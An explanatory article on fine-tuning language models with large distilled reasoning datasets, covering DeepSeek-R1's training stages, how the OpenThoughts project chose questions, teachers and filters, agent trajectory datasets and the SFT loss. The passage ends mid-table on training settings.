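# Fine-tuning language models on large distilled reasoning datasets and its effects

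## What reasoning traces and distillation are

Reasoning distillation means training a language model on worked solutions written by another, usually stronger, model. The solutions include the intermediate steps as well as the answers, and a developer may use hundreds of thousands or millions of them. In the best-known case, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 along with six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples. Developers now use the method to make small models better at mathematics and code, to prepare large ones for reinforcement learning, and to combine several specialised models into one.

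A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The vocabulary has 128,000 tokens in one of DeepSeek's later models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026) and 152,000 in Reflection's model Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

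Training adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) so that these probabilities shift. Pretraining does this on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes later and keeps the same prediction task, but on a far smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with a response that the developer wants. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, define the quantity that SFT minimises as an average over all the examples. A single example contributes

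$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, T is the number of tokens in the response, and the term inside the logarithm is the probability the model assigns to the t-th response token given the prompt and all earlier tokens. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes the model hardest on tokens it was unlikely to write.

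### Traces, teachers and students

In SFT for reasoning the response has two parts, a reasoning trace and then the answer. The trace, also called the chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before it answers. An invented training example might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
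| Question | Pencils come in packs of 12. A teacher needs 100 pencils and has 31. How many packs must she buy? |
| Trace | She is short by 100 − 31 = 69 pencils. 69 / 12 = 5.75, so 5 packs. Wait, 5 packs hold only 60 pencils, which leaves her 9 short. She can't buy part of a pack, so it has to be 6. Check: 6 × 12 = 72, and 72 + 31 = 103, which is enough. |
| Answer | 6 packs |

The model that writes the trace is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. The student takes the question as input and learns to predict every token of the trace and the answer. Training this way includes no check on the arithmetic, so if the trace had given 69 / 12 as 6.75, the student would have learned to predict that too. This is why developers filter their examples. Real traces are much longer than this one. The examples in DeepSeek's set average 5,355 tokens and contain many turns like the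 "Wait" above.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no worked solutions. The model writes its own attempts, and a program confirms the final answers by comparing a number with a reference or by running code against test cases. For R1, DeepSeek drew 16 attempts at each question and scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

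Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Each correct attempt then gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, the question gives no training signal. SFT can still learn from such a question because the teacher's solution supplies a target for every token, whether or not the student could have solved the problem.

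### Text or probabilities

The word "distillation" covers two rather different transfers. Distillation from text, the kind that large reasoning datasets serve, uses only the tokens that the teacher happened to write. The other kind uses the probabilities behind them. Take the point in the example just after "so 5 packs." The teacher might have given 60% to "Wait", 25% to "But" and the rest to thousands of other tokens. The text preserves "Wait" and nothing else. Matching probabilities makes the whole list the target, usually by shrinking a measure of the gap between the two models called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the direction that *DeepSeek-V4* uses, it is

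$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_E) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_E(v)}$$

where v runs over the vocabulary, the first model is the student and E is the teacher. It is zero when the two lists agree.

Probabilities carry more information than text, but they are harder to get and store. A trace of 5,000 tokens is a few pages of text, but with a vocabulary of 128,000, it has 640 million probabilities. DeepSeek found it prohibitive to store them for all of its teachers, even on disk, and rebuilt them when needed from a more compact internal state. The developer also has to run the teacher itself, and if the two models have different vocabularies, their probabilities don't line up without extra work. Text avoids these problems, so anyone who can get a model to write out its reasoning can train another model on the result.

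Which model generates the training text is a separate choice. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores its tokens, so the student gets corrections on its own mistakes rather than examples of correct solutions from the teacher. Unless stated otherwise, "distillation" below means SFT on teacher-generated traces.

### From 2022 to DeepSeek-R1

Training small models on reasoning written by larger ones predates reasoning models. By 2022 researchers knew that very large models solved more problems when prompted to work step by step, and that small models did not. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022), Magister, Mallinson and colleagues noted that such prompts even lowered accuracy in models below about 10 billion parameters. They had PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, write solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems,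 and gave it the correct answers first so that it could fix small mistakes. They discarded the solutions that were still wrong and trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 XXL on the remaining 5,337. It reached 21.99% accuracy, compared with 8.11% when trained on answers alone and 56.9% for PaLM.

The gain did not appear on every benchmark. On StrategyQA, whose questions depend on factual knowledge, the paper's text reports a rise from 68.12% to 71.98%, but its results table lists 71.98% for human-written steps and 67.15% for PaLM's.

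That same month Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to teach students of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters. Their addition was to sample several different traces for each question. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, their largest student scored 5% when prompted to reason without training, 15% after training on answers alone, 33% with one trace per question and 53% with up to 64. They called the method only a distant variant of distillation because they thought the student learns the structure of step-by-step work more than any particular output. How far that is true is still unsettled.

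In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) treated producing the trace as a second task. A prefix on the input indicated whether the student should produce the answer or the trace, and the losses on the two tasks were added during training. The trained student could therefore answer without writing any reasoning. A T5 model with 770 million parameters beat prompted PaLM on one benchmark after training on 80% of the available data. Current practice is nearly the opposite, since the student writes a trace every time and much of the benefit is meant to come from the trace's length.

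These students were trained for single tasks, on traces a few sentences long. The scale increased with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two models built on the same pretrained base, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, and it became good at mathematics and code, though its traces were hard to read. DeepSeek trained the second, R1, in four stages.

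| Stage | Kind of training | What went into it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cold start | SFT on the base model | Thousands of R1-Zero's correct traces, reworked into a readable style |
| 2. First reinforcement learning | RLVR | Rewards for correct answers and for keeping to one language |
| 3. Second SFT | SFT, again on the base model | 804,745 examples, most of them with traces from the stage 2 model |
| 4. Second reinforcement learning | RLVR plus learned reward models | 1,700 steps, with scores for helpfulness and harmlessness in the last 400 |

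A cold start is generally a round of SFT on reasoning traces that prepares a model for reinforcement learning. The stage 3 dataset matters most here. About 600,000 of its examples are reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt and kept only correct ones. The other 200,000 or so cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. Mathematics is the largest category with 395,285 examples, followed by code with 211,129, while science and logic have about 10,000 each. The dataset contains about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained the base model. DeepSeek reported that creating it cost $10,000 in computing time, out of $294,000 for R1-Zero, R1 and the data together.

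DeepSeek then trained six existing open models on the same set, four from the Qwen family and two from Llama, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It used only SFT, with two to three passes over the data. By DeepSeek's own account, the reasoning traces came from the stage 2 model, although it also describes the examples as R1's output. The finished R1 had trained on those traces too, so strictly speaking, R1 and the six smaller models are students of the same teacher.

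### The tests and how to read the scores

Much of the research on distillation reports results on three benchmarks. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Each exam has 15 problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. GPQA Diamond contains doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. LiveCodeBench contains programming-contest problems and evaluates a model's code by running it against tests. Its maintainers keep adding problems so that researchers can choose ones too recent to be in a model's training data.

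Accuracy is the share of problems that a model gets right. Because a model draws its tokens at random, the same model can solve a problem once and fail it the next time, and a two-paper AIME year has just 30 problems, so one lucky answer moves the score by more than three points. Researchers therefore sample many attempts and average them. DeepSeek used 64 per problem on AIME and called the average pass@1. The related measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

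$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A problem that the model solves one time in twenty has a pass@1 of 0.05 but a pass@64 of about 0.96. So pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k at large k comes closer to measuring which problems it can solve at all. On AIME 2024, R1 had a pass@1 of 79.8% and a pass@64 of 90.0%.

All of these scores are history now, and useful only for comparison. The pass@1 figures in *DeepSeek-R1* for R1, for two of the six students and for GPT-4o, a large model of 2024 that does not write long traces, were:

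| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on contest mathematics but well below it on science and code, so whether a distilled model beats a larger one depends heavily on the test. The 32-billion-parameter student also outscored a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

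R1's stage 3 model was trained from the base model again, largely on filtered output from the stage 2 model, yet it scored higher on AIME (78.1% versus 74.0%). The filtering is probably part of the reason, since it kept wrong attempts out of the training set.

### Where developers use it now

Training small models remains the most obvious use of distillation because, as Ho and colleagues noted in 2022, the largest models cost too much to run at scale. But distillation has also become a routine step in building large models, where the teacher need not be bigger than the student.

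*GLM-4.5* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Zhipu AI used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both before and after reinforcement learning. Zhipu trained three experts, for reasoning, general chat and agent tasks (in which a model uses tools over many steps). Each expert began with a cold start, a small amount of SFT on long traces, and then went through reinforcement learning. Zhipu then collected millions of samples from the experts, filtered them, and trained the base model on them by SFT, which gave one model the skills of all three. For a later model in the series, *GLM-5* (2026) again reports SFT on reasoning, coding and agent data, with on-policy distillation as a final step to limit the loss of skills between stages.

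Merging has since moved further in that direction. DeepSeek trained its V4 specialists by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and used more than ten of them as teachers for a single student. The student wrote its own text and was trained to match the teachers' probabilities for every possible next token. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a version with seven specialists that needs less compute, because the teacher scores only the token the student wrote at each step. DeepSeek had rejected this method because it made training unstable. Beam's developers also merge their experts by on-policy distillation.

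These recipes still use SFT on written traces. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a paper on merging with several teachers, cites evidence that SFT on the specialists' correct answers can recover most of the gain if the specialists have stayed close to the student. On-policy distillation also needs a student that can already write a usable attempt. Motif 3's student had already been through general SFT.

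## How a dataset of reasoning traces is built

DeepSeek published its six student models but not the 800,000 examples used to train them, so other developers had to work out which questions and traces make good training data. The most thorough public attempt is OpenThoughts, a project of researchers at universities and companies. For this project, Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, testing the pipeline one step at a time (*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, 2026).

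Each experiment tested one option at one step. The researchers built 31,600 examples with that option, trained the same student model on them (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model) and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks, three in math, three in programming and two in science. They kept the best-scoring option and moved on to the next step. They chose 31,600 examples, midway between 10,000 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, because a dataset of that size was small enough to repeat the experiment many times and large enough to show differences between options. They held back four more benchmarks until the end.

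This procedure doesn't test most combinations of options, and nearly all the steps used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, which the researchers later replaced. It also ranks options by their average score over all subjects, so a code dataset can rank higher because it raises science scores. That advantage can disappear when the code data is mixed with science data. In an appendix to their 2025 preprint, Guha and colleagues report that models trained on two different code datasets scored 47.3% and 36.7% on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark. When the researchers combined each code dataset with the same science dataset, both mixtures scored 52.7%.

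### Finding and mixing questions

Some questions are human-written and come from contest archives and forums such as StackExchange. A language model writes others, either from a prompt alone or from a seed text such as a web page. Guha and colleagues tried 27 sources for code, 21 for math and 14 for science. They took 31,600 questions from each source, repeating questions where a source was too small, and had DeepSeek-R1 answer all of them, even those that already had a solution.

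| Subject | Two of the best sources | Student's score in that subject | Score with the lowest-ranked source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Contest problems from OpenCodeReasoning; StackExchange puzzles that ask for the shortest program | 27.5%; 25.3% | 7.0% |
| Math | Model-written problems from OpenMath-2-Math; human-written problems from NuminaMath | 58.8%; 58.5% | 38.6% |
| Science | Questions that a model extracted from organic chemistry textbooks; StackExchange physics | 45.3%; 43.2% | 21.1% |

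The choice of question source mattered more than almost anything else in the study, but how the questions were produced did not predict how the sources ranked. Model-written math problems did as well as human-written ones, and simple methods of generating questions sometimes beat elaborate ones.

Mixing many sources didn't help. For code, the average over all eight benchmarks was 39.9% with the single best source, 41.3% with the best two, 38.6% with four and 36.4% with sixteen. Every mix had 31,600 examples, so only an eighth of the sixteen-source mix came from the best two sources, and the rest came from lower-ranked ones. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of adding lower-ranked sources. The final recipe uses one source for math and two each for code and science.

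### Keeping the hard questions

Those five sources held about 4.1 million questions, far too many to answer with long traces. Guha and colleagues compared several ways to choose among them, including small text classifiers and measures of how much questions differ in meaning, both commonly used to select pretraining data. Two methods that use a language model did better.

The first filter, which worked best for code, has GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate each question's difficulty and keeps the hardest. The second, which worked best for math and science, has a model answer each question and keeps the questions with the longest answers, on the theory that harder problems take more text. Compared with random selection, the best filter added about 4 points for math and 6 for code. AI Engineer's *OpenThoughts*, a write-up of a 2025 talk by project member Ryan Marten, gives a plausible reason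 for this difference between subjects: an easy programming task can still need many lines of code, whereas the answer to a contest math problem is a single number, so nearly all the length there is reasoning.

Difficulty ratings from a small model, GPT-4o-mini, were related to how often DeepSeek-R1 solved math problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved over 75% of the problems rated easiest on a ten-point scale and under 57% of those rated hardest.

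### Duplicates and benchmark questions

Public question sets contain problems copied from one another, so the same problem often appears more than once. The researchers compared three policies: keeping duplicates, removing exact copies, and removing near-copies found by string comparison. None was consistently best. The final recipe removes exact copies from the math and science questions and keeps duplicates in the code questions.

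Questions that also appear in a benchmark are a more serious problem, because a student that has trained on the test can score well without having learned much. Guha and colleagues discard a training example if it fails either of two checks. One compares the whole example with each benchmark question, character by character:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

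LCS is the length of the longest sequence of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and the bars stand for the length of each text. A score of 75 counts as a match. The other check looks for any run of 13 tokens that the two texts share, which can catch matches the first check misses. For example, if a 200-character benchmark question sits inside a 300-character prompt, the similarity is at least 67, which may fall short of 75. A question of that length will normally contain a run of 13 tokens, so the second check will still catch it.

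To set the thresholds, the researchers mixed 3,092 benchmark questions with 3,000 clean ones. Some of the benchmark questions were exact copies, and others were altered with surrounding text, synonyms or new formatting. The checks missed 12 of the benchmark questions and removed 1.4% of the clean ones. Both checks compare strings, so a problem rewritten from scratch can still pass with its solution unchanged.

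Leaked questions inflate scores more on some benchmarks than on others. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, searched the data collected for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. This data included many reasoning traces. The search found benchmark questions, and in some cases entire test sets, in well-known collections such as Flan and Nemotron. *Olmo 3* then compared a model trained on the original data with one trained on the cleaned data. Cleaning substantially lowered scores on some benchmarks, including DROP, a reading test. Memorisation may not explain all of this drop, because cleaning also removed the benchmarks' own training questions, which are legitimate practice for the test. On GSM8K, which had leaked completely, the model trained on the cleaned data scored higher, probably because the leaked copies had a different format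 from the test.

### Several answers per question

A teacher model writes a different trace each time it answers a question, so a developer with few good questions can ask each one repeatedly. Guha and colleagues tried 1, 4 and 16 answers per question while keeping the total at 31,600 examples, so the dataset with 16 answers per question had only 1,975 questions.

That large cut in the number of questions barely hurt performance. In science, the averages for all nine combinations of answer count and duplicate policy lay between 34.2% and 36.2%, with standard errors of about 0.4 points, and the top result used 16 answers per question. In code, 16 answers with exact copies removed beat one answer with no removal by 0.7 points. In math, 4 answers came first and 16 second. The researchers chose 16 everywhere because it scales better, yielding sixteen times as many examples from the same questions.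 The data is no cheaper per example, since the teacher still has to write every trace.

### Checking the answers

The usual way to check a trace is to check where it ends up. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) describes a set of two million DeepSeek-R1 responses with a different check for each kind of task:

| Task | Check | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Contest math | A program compares the answer with the reference as a mathematical expression | Match |
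| Contest programming | The code runs against unit tests, each of which gives an input and the expected output | 90% of tests |
| Edits to real software | A language model compares the code with what the human programmer wrote | 90 out of 100 |
| Technical questions from StackExchange | A language model compares the response with the most upvoted answer | 90 out of 100 |
| Predicting what a piece of code will output | Direct comparison with the real output | Exact match |

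About 900,000 responses passed, so checking discarded more than half of those the contributors had generated. Problems can also be designed for automatic checking. For part of *Olmo 3*'s midtraining data, its developers wrote programs that generate problems whose answers Python can confirm, collected traces from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and kept the correct ones.

OpenThoughts3, the final OpenThoughts dataset, does not filter its answers. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers for each subject, applied one filter at a time and trained on 31,600 of the answers that passed. For math, training on a random half gave an average score of 41.6%, while training on the half that a GPT model judged correct gave 40.0%. Filters on the style of the text did no better, and removing traces with long paragraphs lowered the average to 38.0%. In code and science some filters beat the random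 half, but no filter clearly beat training on all 63,200 answers in any subject. That comparison favours the unfiltered set, which had twice as many examples and cost twice as much to train on. But a developer who has already paid for the answers has to choose between the full set and a filtered one.

Marten guesses that wrong answers do little harm because a failed attempt at a hard problem can still contain useful reasoning. Checking also removes some good examples, because a strict program rejects correct answers in an unexpected format and can't judge proofs. Dropping proof questions from an earlier OpenThoughts dataset lowered the average score from 41.9% to 39.4%. When the researchers replaced a language-model judge with a rule-based checker, the dataset shrank from 114,000 examples to 83,000 and the student's score on AIME 2025 fell from 44.0% to 22.7%.

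The result may not hold for larger students. With the earlier dataset, Guha and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter student did better on unchecked data (45.0% against 41.9%), while a 32-billion-parameter student did better on checked data (64.5% against 62.1%). The larger student improved even though checking removed about a third of the questions, reducing them from 173,000 to 114,000 according to Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B*. This is a single pair of runs, but it is a good reason not to treat "filtering doesn't help" as a general rule.

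When there is no reference answer, traces can be selected by whether their answer matches the majority of several generated answers. The researchers tested this by classifying US Supreme Court opinions as liberal, conservative or neither. R1 labelled 2,000 opinions five times each. A 7-billion-parameter student reached 81.9% accuracy after training on the traces whose labels matched the majority, and 82.8% after training on those whose labels matched the legal experts' labels.

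Many developers still check whether each trace reaches the correct answer. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a report on a set of Arabic AI models, describes a dataset that keeps only traces whose final answer matches the known solution, as judged by a larger model. Its developers first tried translating English traces, but the results mixed languages. They then had three Qwen3 models reason in Arabic from the start by beginning each trace with an Arabic phrase.

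Developers also filter by length, often just to save memory. When Guha and colleagues tested this on 12,000 examples, removing every trace longer than 8,192 tokens lowered the average score on four benchmarks from 51.4% to 42.3%, and a limit of 2,048 tokens lowered it to 34.2%. Some of that loss comes from having fewer examples, since the removed ones weren't replaced. Cutting text from within traces appears safer. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed about 20% of the tokens from 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, always from the middle of a trace. An 8-billion-parameter student averaged 67.5% on three benchmarks with the shortened traces and 65.8% with the full ones. Keeping only the beginnings or only the ends gave worse results than the full traces.

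### Choosing the teacher

A weaker model can be a better teacher. Guha and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher with QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model from the Qwen team, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. R1 beats QwQ-32B by 9 points on the programming benchmark CodeElo, 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. But QwQ-32B's students did better than R1's, averaging 44.2% against 42.3% with code questions and 44.2% against 41.6% with math questions.

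The gap between the two teachers is smaller over all twelve benchmarks than over those three, with R1 averaging 65.3% and QwQ-32B 64.2%. QwQ-32B is ahead on both AIME exams and on LiveCodeBench. The students' gains also varied, and R1's students scored higher on code when they were trained on math questions. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was the weakest teacher by a wide margin, and its students averaged 29.0% when trained on code questions. It often leaves out the marks that show where its code begins, so the scoring program counts its answers as wrong, and its students may have learned to do the same. A model's benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to its value as a teacher, probably because some traces are easier for a small model to learn from than others.

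### From 75,000 questions to 1.2 million examples

The researchers first fixed how many examples they wanted in each subject and then calculated how many questions each step would need. These are the rounded counts at each stage:

| Stage | Math | Code | Science | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After difficulty filtering | 180,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| After removing duplicates | 80,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 | 190,000 |
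| After random sampling | 53,000 | 16,000 | 6,000 | 75,000 |
| With 16 answers each | 850,000 | 250,000 | 100,000 | 1,200,000 |

So the 1.2 million examples contain at most 75,000 different questions, or slightly fewer, since the code questions may include repeats. In a sample of 12,000 examples the average trace was 11,593 tokens long. At that length, the whole dataset has

$$1{,}200{,}000 \times 11{,}593 \approx 13.9 \text{ billion tokens}$$

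or about three times as many as DeepSeek's set of 800,000 examples. The true total may be somewhat different because the sample contained only complete traces, and Hwang and colleagues had to screen out unfinished ones when they used the dataset. Training made five passes over the data, so the student, OpenThinker3-7B, processed roughly 70 billion tokens.

It was the fourth model in a series that began in January 2025 with Bespoke-Stratos, whose training set had 16,700 examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

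| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% | 27.4% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% | 38.8% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% | 64.5% |

The first two steps in the series multiplied the number of examples by seven and then by nine. The last step increased it by only a fifth, yet the score on AIME 2025 rose by almost 15 points, so most of that gain probably came from better questions and a better teacher. The traces may also have become longer, in which case the amount of training text grew by more than a fifth.

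A direct comparison of datasets supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each of three large datasets and averaged its scores on twelve benchmarks, eight from the experiments and four they had held back. The model scored 24.0% before training, 55.3% after training on OpenThoughts3, 47.3% with a million examples from the data for NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano model, and 42.1% with 1.4 million examples from the AM dataset. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 42.9%, though it started from a different Qwen model.

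Choosing the best of many options by their scores on eight benchmarks inflates the winner's scores on those benchmarks, so the held-back benchmarks are a fairer test. OpenThinker3-7B kept its lead over DeepSeek's student on three of the four held-back benchmarks. It lost that lead on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist questions, where it scored 10.2%. The starting model scored 12.7% before fine-tuning.

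### Agent trajectories

Many of the newer datasets record agents at work. Each example is a trajectory, a series of many turns in which the model reasons, issues a command or tool call, and receives the result. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) applied the OpenThoughts method to trajectories, with over 100 experiments of 10,000 trajectories each. The student model was Qwen3-8B. The main tests were SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs bugs in real software projects, and two sets of command-line tasks, one of them Terminal-Bench 2.0.

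Several findings carried over. The source of the tasks mattered most. Across 95 sources, scores on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified ranged from zero to 32.3%. Choosing tasks on which GPT-5 wrote long responses added about 3 points over choosing at random. The strongest model was again not the best teacher. GPT-5.3-Codex outperformed the other candidates on the benchmarks, but models trained on its outputs averaged 11.9%, compared with 18.2% for models trained on outputs from GLM-4.7, an older open model from Zhipu. The best filter for trajectories removed those with fewer than five turns.

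Student models trained on the best single source repaired software well but scored only 4.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Mixing the best four sources raised that score to 8.2% and lowered the software repair score by about one point. This would make sense if the benchmarks need different skills and no single source covers them all.

Sampling more answers to the same questions also eventually stops helping. When the team enlarged the dataset from 31,600 to 100,000 trajectories by having the teacher attempt the same tasks again, scores stopped improving. One of the four sources, a forum about the cryptocurrency platform Tezos, had only 997 different tasks. The team had a language model rewrite those into more than 21,000 variants, and scores began to rise again, even though the underlying problems hadn't changed. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the final 100,000 trajectories averaged 44.8%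 on seven benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for a model of the same size that NVIDIA had trained on 264,000.

Checking agent trajectories takes more resources, because each task needs a working copy of some software. *SWE-Next* (2026) reports running 102,582 candidate tasks from real projects and keeping 2,308, about 2%. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for math and web research, also checks the form of its research trajectories and removes any that contain an invalid tool call, an action without a matching result or a garbled tool response. For one experiment, it assembled 22,309 command-line trajectories, of which 15,748 had completed the task.

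*Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, is the largest agent dataset with a published breakdown among these projects. It contains 207,489 trajectories from 20,000 changes to real software in nine programming languages, or about ten per change. The trajectories come from two teacher models, MiniMax-M2.5, which wrote out its reasoning, and Qwen3.5-122B, which did not, so that students can learn both modes.

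### The main open datasets

| Dataset | Size | Teacher | Subjects | Checks and filters on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-17k (2025) | 16,700 examples | DeepSeek-R1 | Mainly math and code | Answer comparison, unit tests |
| OpenThoughts-114K (2025) | 114,000 examples | DeepSeek-R1 | Math, code, science, puzzles | Answer comparison and unit tests, except in science |
| SYNTHETIC-1 (2025) | 2 million responses, 900,000 after checking | DeepSeek-R1 | Math, code, technical questions | Programs, unit tests and language-model judges |
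| OpenThoughts3 (2025) | 1.2 million examples | QwQ-32B | Math, code, science | None |
| *Olmo 3*, program-checked part (2025) | About 250 million tokens in a trial run | GPT-4.1, o4-mini | Problems that a program generates | Python programs |
| OpenThoughts-Agent (2026) | 100,000 trajectories | GLM-4.7 | Software repair, command-line tasks | At least five turns |
| Open-SWE-Traces (2026) | 207,489 trajectories | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5-122B | Software engineering | Permissive licences only |
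| SWE-Next (2026) | 3,700 trajectories | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5-mini | Software engineering | Tasks tested by running them |

Other collections are used mainly as sources for new datasets. OpenMathReasoning and OpenCodeReasoning gather problems from contest sites and forums, and OpenCodeReasoning is one of OpenThoughts3's two code sources. *Olmo 3* tested nine ways of rewriting OpenMathReasoning and got the best results when GPT-4.1 tidied the wording and formatting but kept all the reasoning. In contrast to million-example datasets, s1 and LIMO each contain only about 1,000 hand-picked problems.

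Datasets with a million reasoning traces are now common. *SoFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, cites three from 2026 with that number in their titles. Two contain traces from GLM-5.1, and one contains traces from Kimi K2.5.

The number of examples in a dataset is a poor guide to how much text it contains. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes training on the English chat records with reasoning in NVIDIA's Nemotron Post-Training Dataset v2. Removing damaged records and those over 8,192 tokens left 536,258 examples with 906 million tokens to learn from, about 1,700 per example. OpenThoughts3 has just over twice as many examples but about fifteen times as much text.

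## What happens during training

A training program joins each example into one sequence of tokens: the question, then the trace, then the answer. The loss from the first section can then be written for the whole sequence, with a switch on each token:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} m_t \,\log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

Here s is the full sequence, N is its length, and m is 1 for tokens in the trace or answer and 0 for tokens in the question. Setting m to 0 is called masking. The student still uses the question to predict the trace and answer, but training doesn't reward it for predicting the question itself. Users will supply the questions, so there is little point in teaching the student to write them.

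Suppose the student gives three target tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303, so the third token accounts for about three quarters of the total loss of 3.101.

The formula gives every response token the same weight. In the pencil problem from the first section, the "Wait" that leads to the right answer counts no more than a "the" or a "so". (Some versions, including the one *VCORE* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from, also divide each example's loss by its length, so a token in a short trace counts for more than one in a long trace.) Tokens differ only in how well the student already predicts them. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the push on a target token's raw score is 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. That gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the three tokens above. Much of a math trace is easy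 to predict. Before any fine-tuning, the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B already gave the tokens of its training solutions an average probability of 0.81.

Most of the benefit comes from training on the trace. *Distilling the Essence* (Chen, Kothapalli et al., 2025) trained Qwen3 students of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the loss on different combinations of the question, trace and answer. (The loss combined the teacher's text with its probabilities, so this isn't pure SFT.) Every version that included the trace did far better on AIME than those that left it out, and adding the question or the answer made little difference. One reason is that traces repeat both. Of 100 OpenThoughts traces, a language-model judge rated 99 as containing everything in the question and 89 as containing everything in the answer.

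In the same experiments, training on only the first half of every example kept about 91% of the accuracy with half the compute, while training on only the second half did much worse. All these examples were under 4,000 tokens, so the result may not hold for the much longer traces in newer datasets.

### The teacher's text and the student's own

During training, the student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding text. If the student would have written a different token at position 200, the loss reflects the error, but the student still predicts token 201 from what the teacher wrote. This makes training fast, because a GPU can process all the positions in a trace at once.

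During SFT, the student learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it must continue its own, including any mistakes. Yu and colleagues list this mismatch, called exposure bias, among the basic limitations of SFT. Long traces make it worse because they leave more room for mistakes. At one mistake per 1,000 tokens, a 5,000-token trace would contain five on average, and each could lead the student into text unlike anything in its training data. Traces in which the teacher corrects its own mistakes probably help, but the student may make different ones. On-policy distillation avoids the mismatch by training the student on text it generates itself.

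### Settings and computing cost

The main settings are the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the batch size (how many examples go into one update) and the number of epochs, or passes over the data. Guha and colleagues searched for good values at several dataset sizes and settled on these:

| Training examples | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 0.00001 | 32 | 13 |
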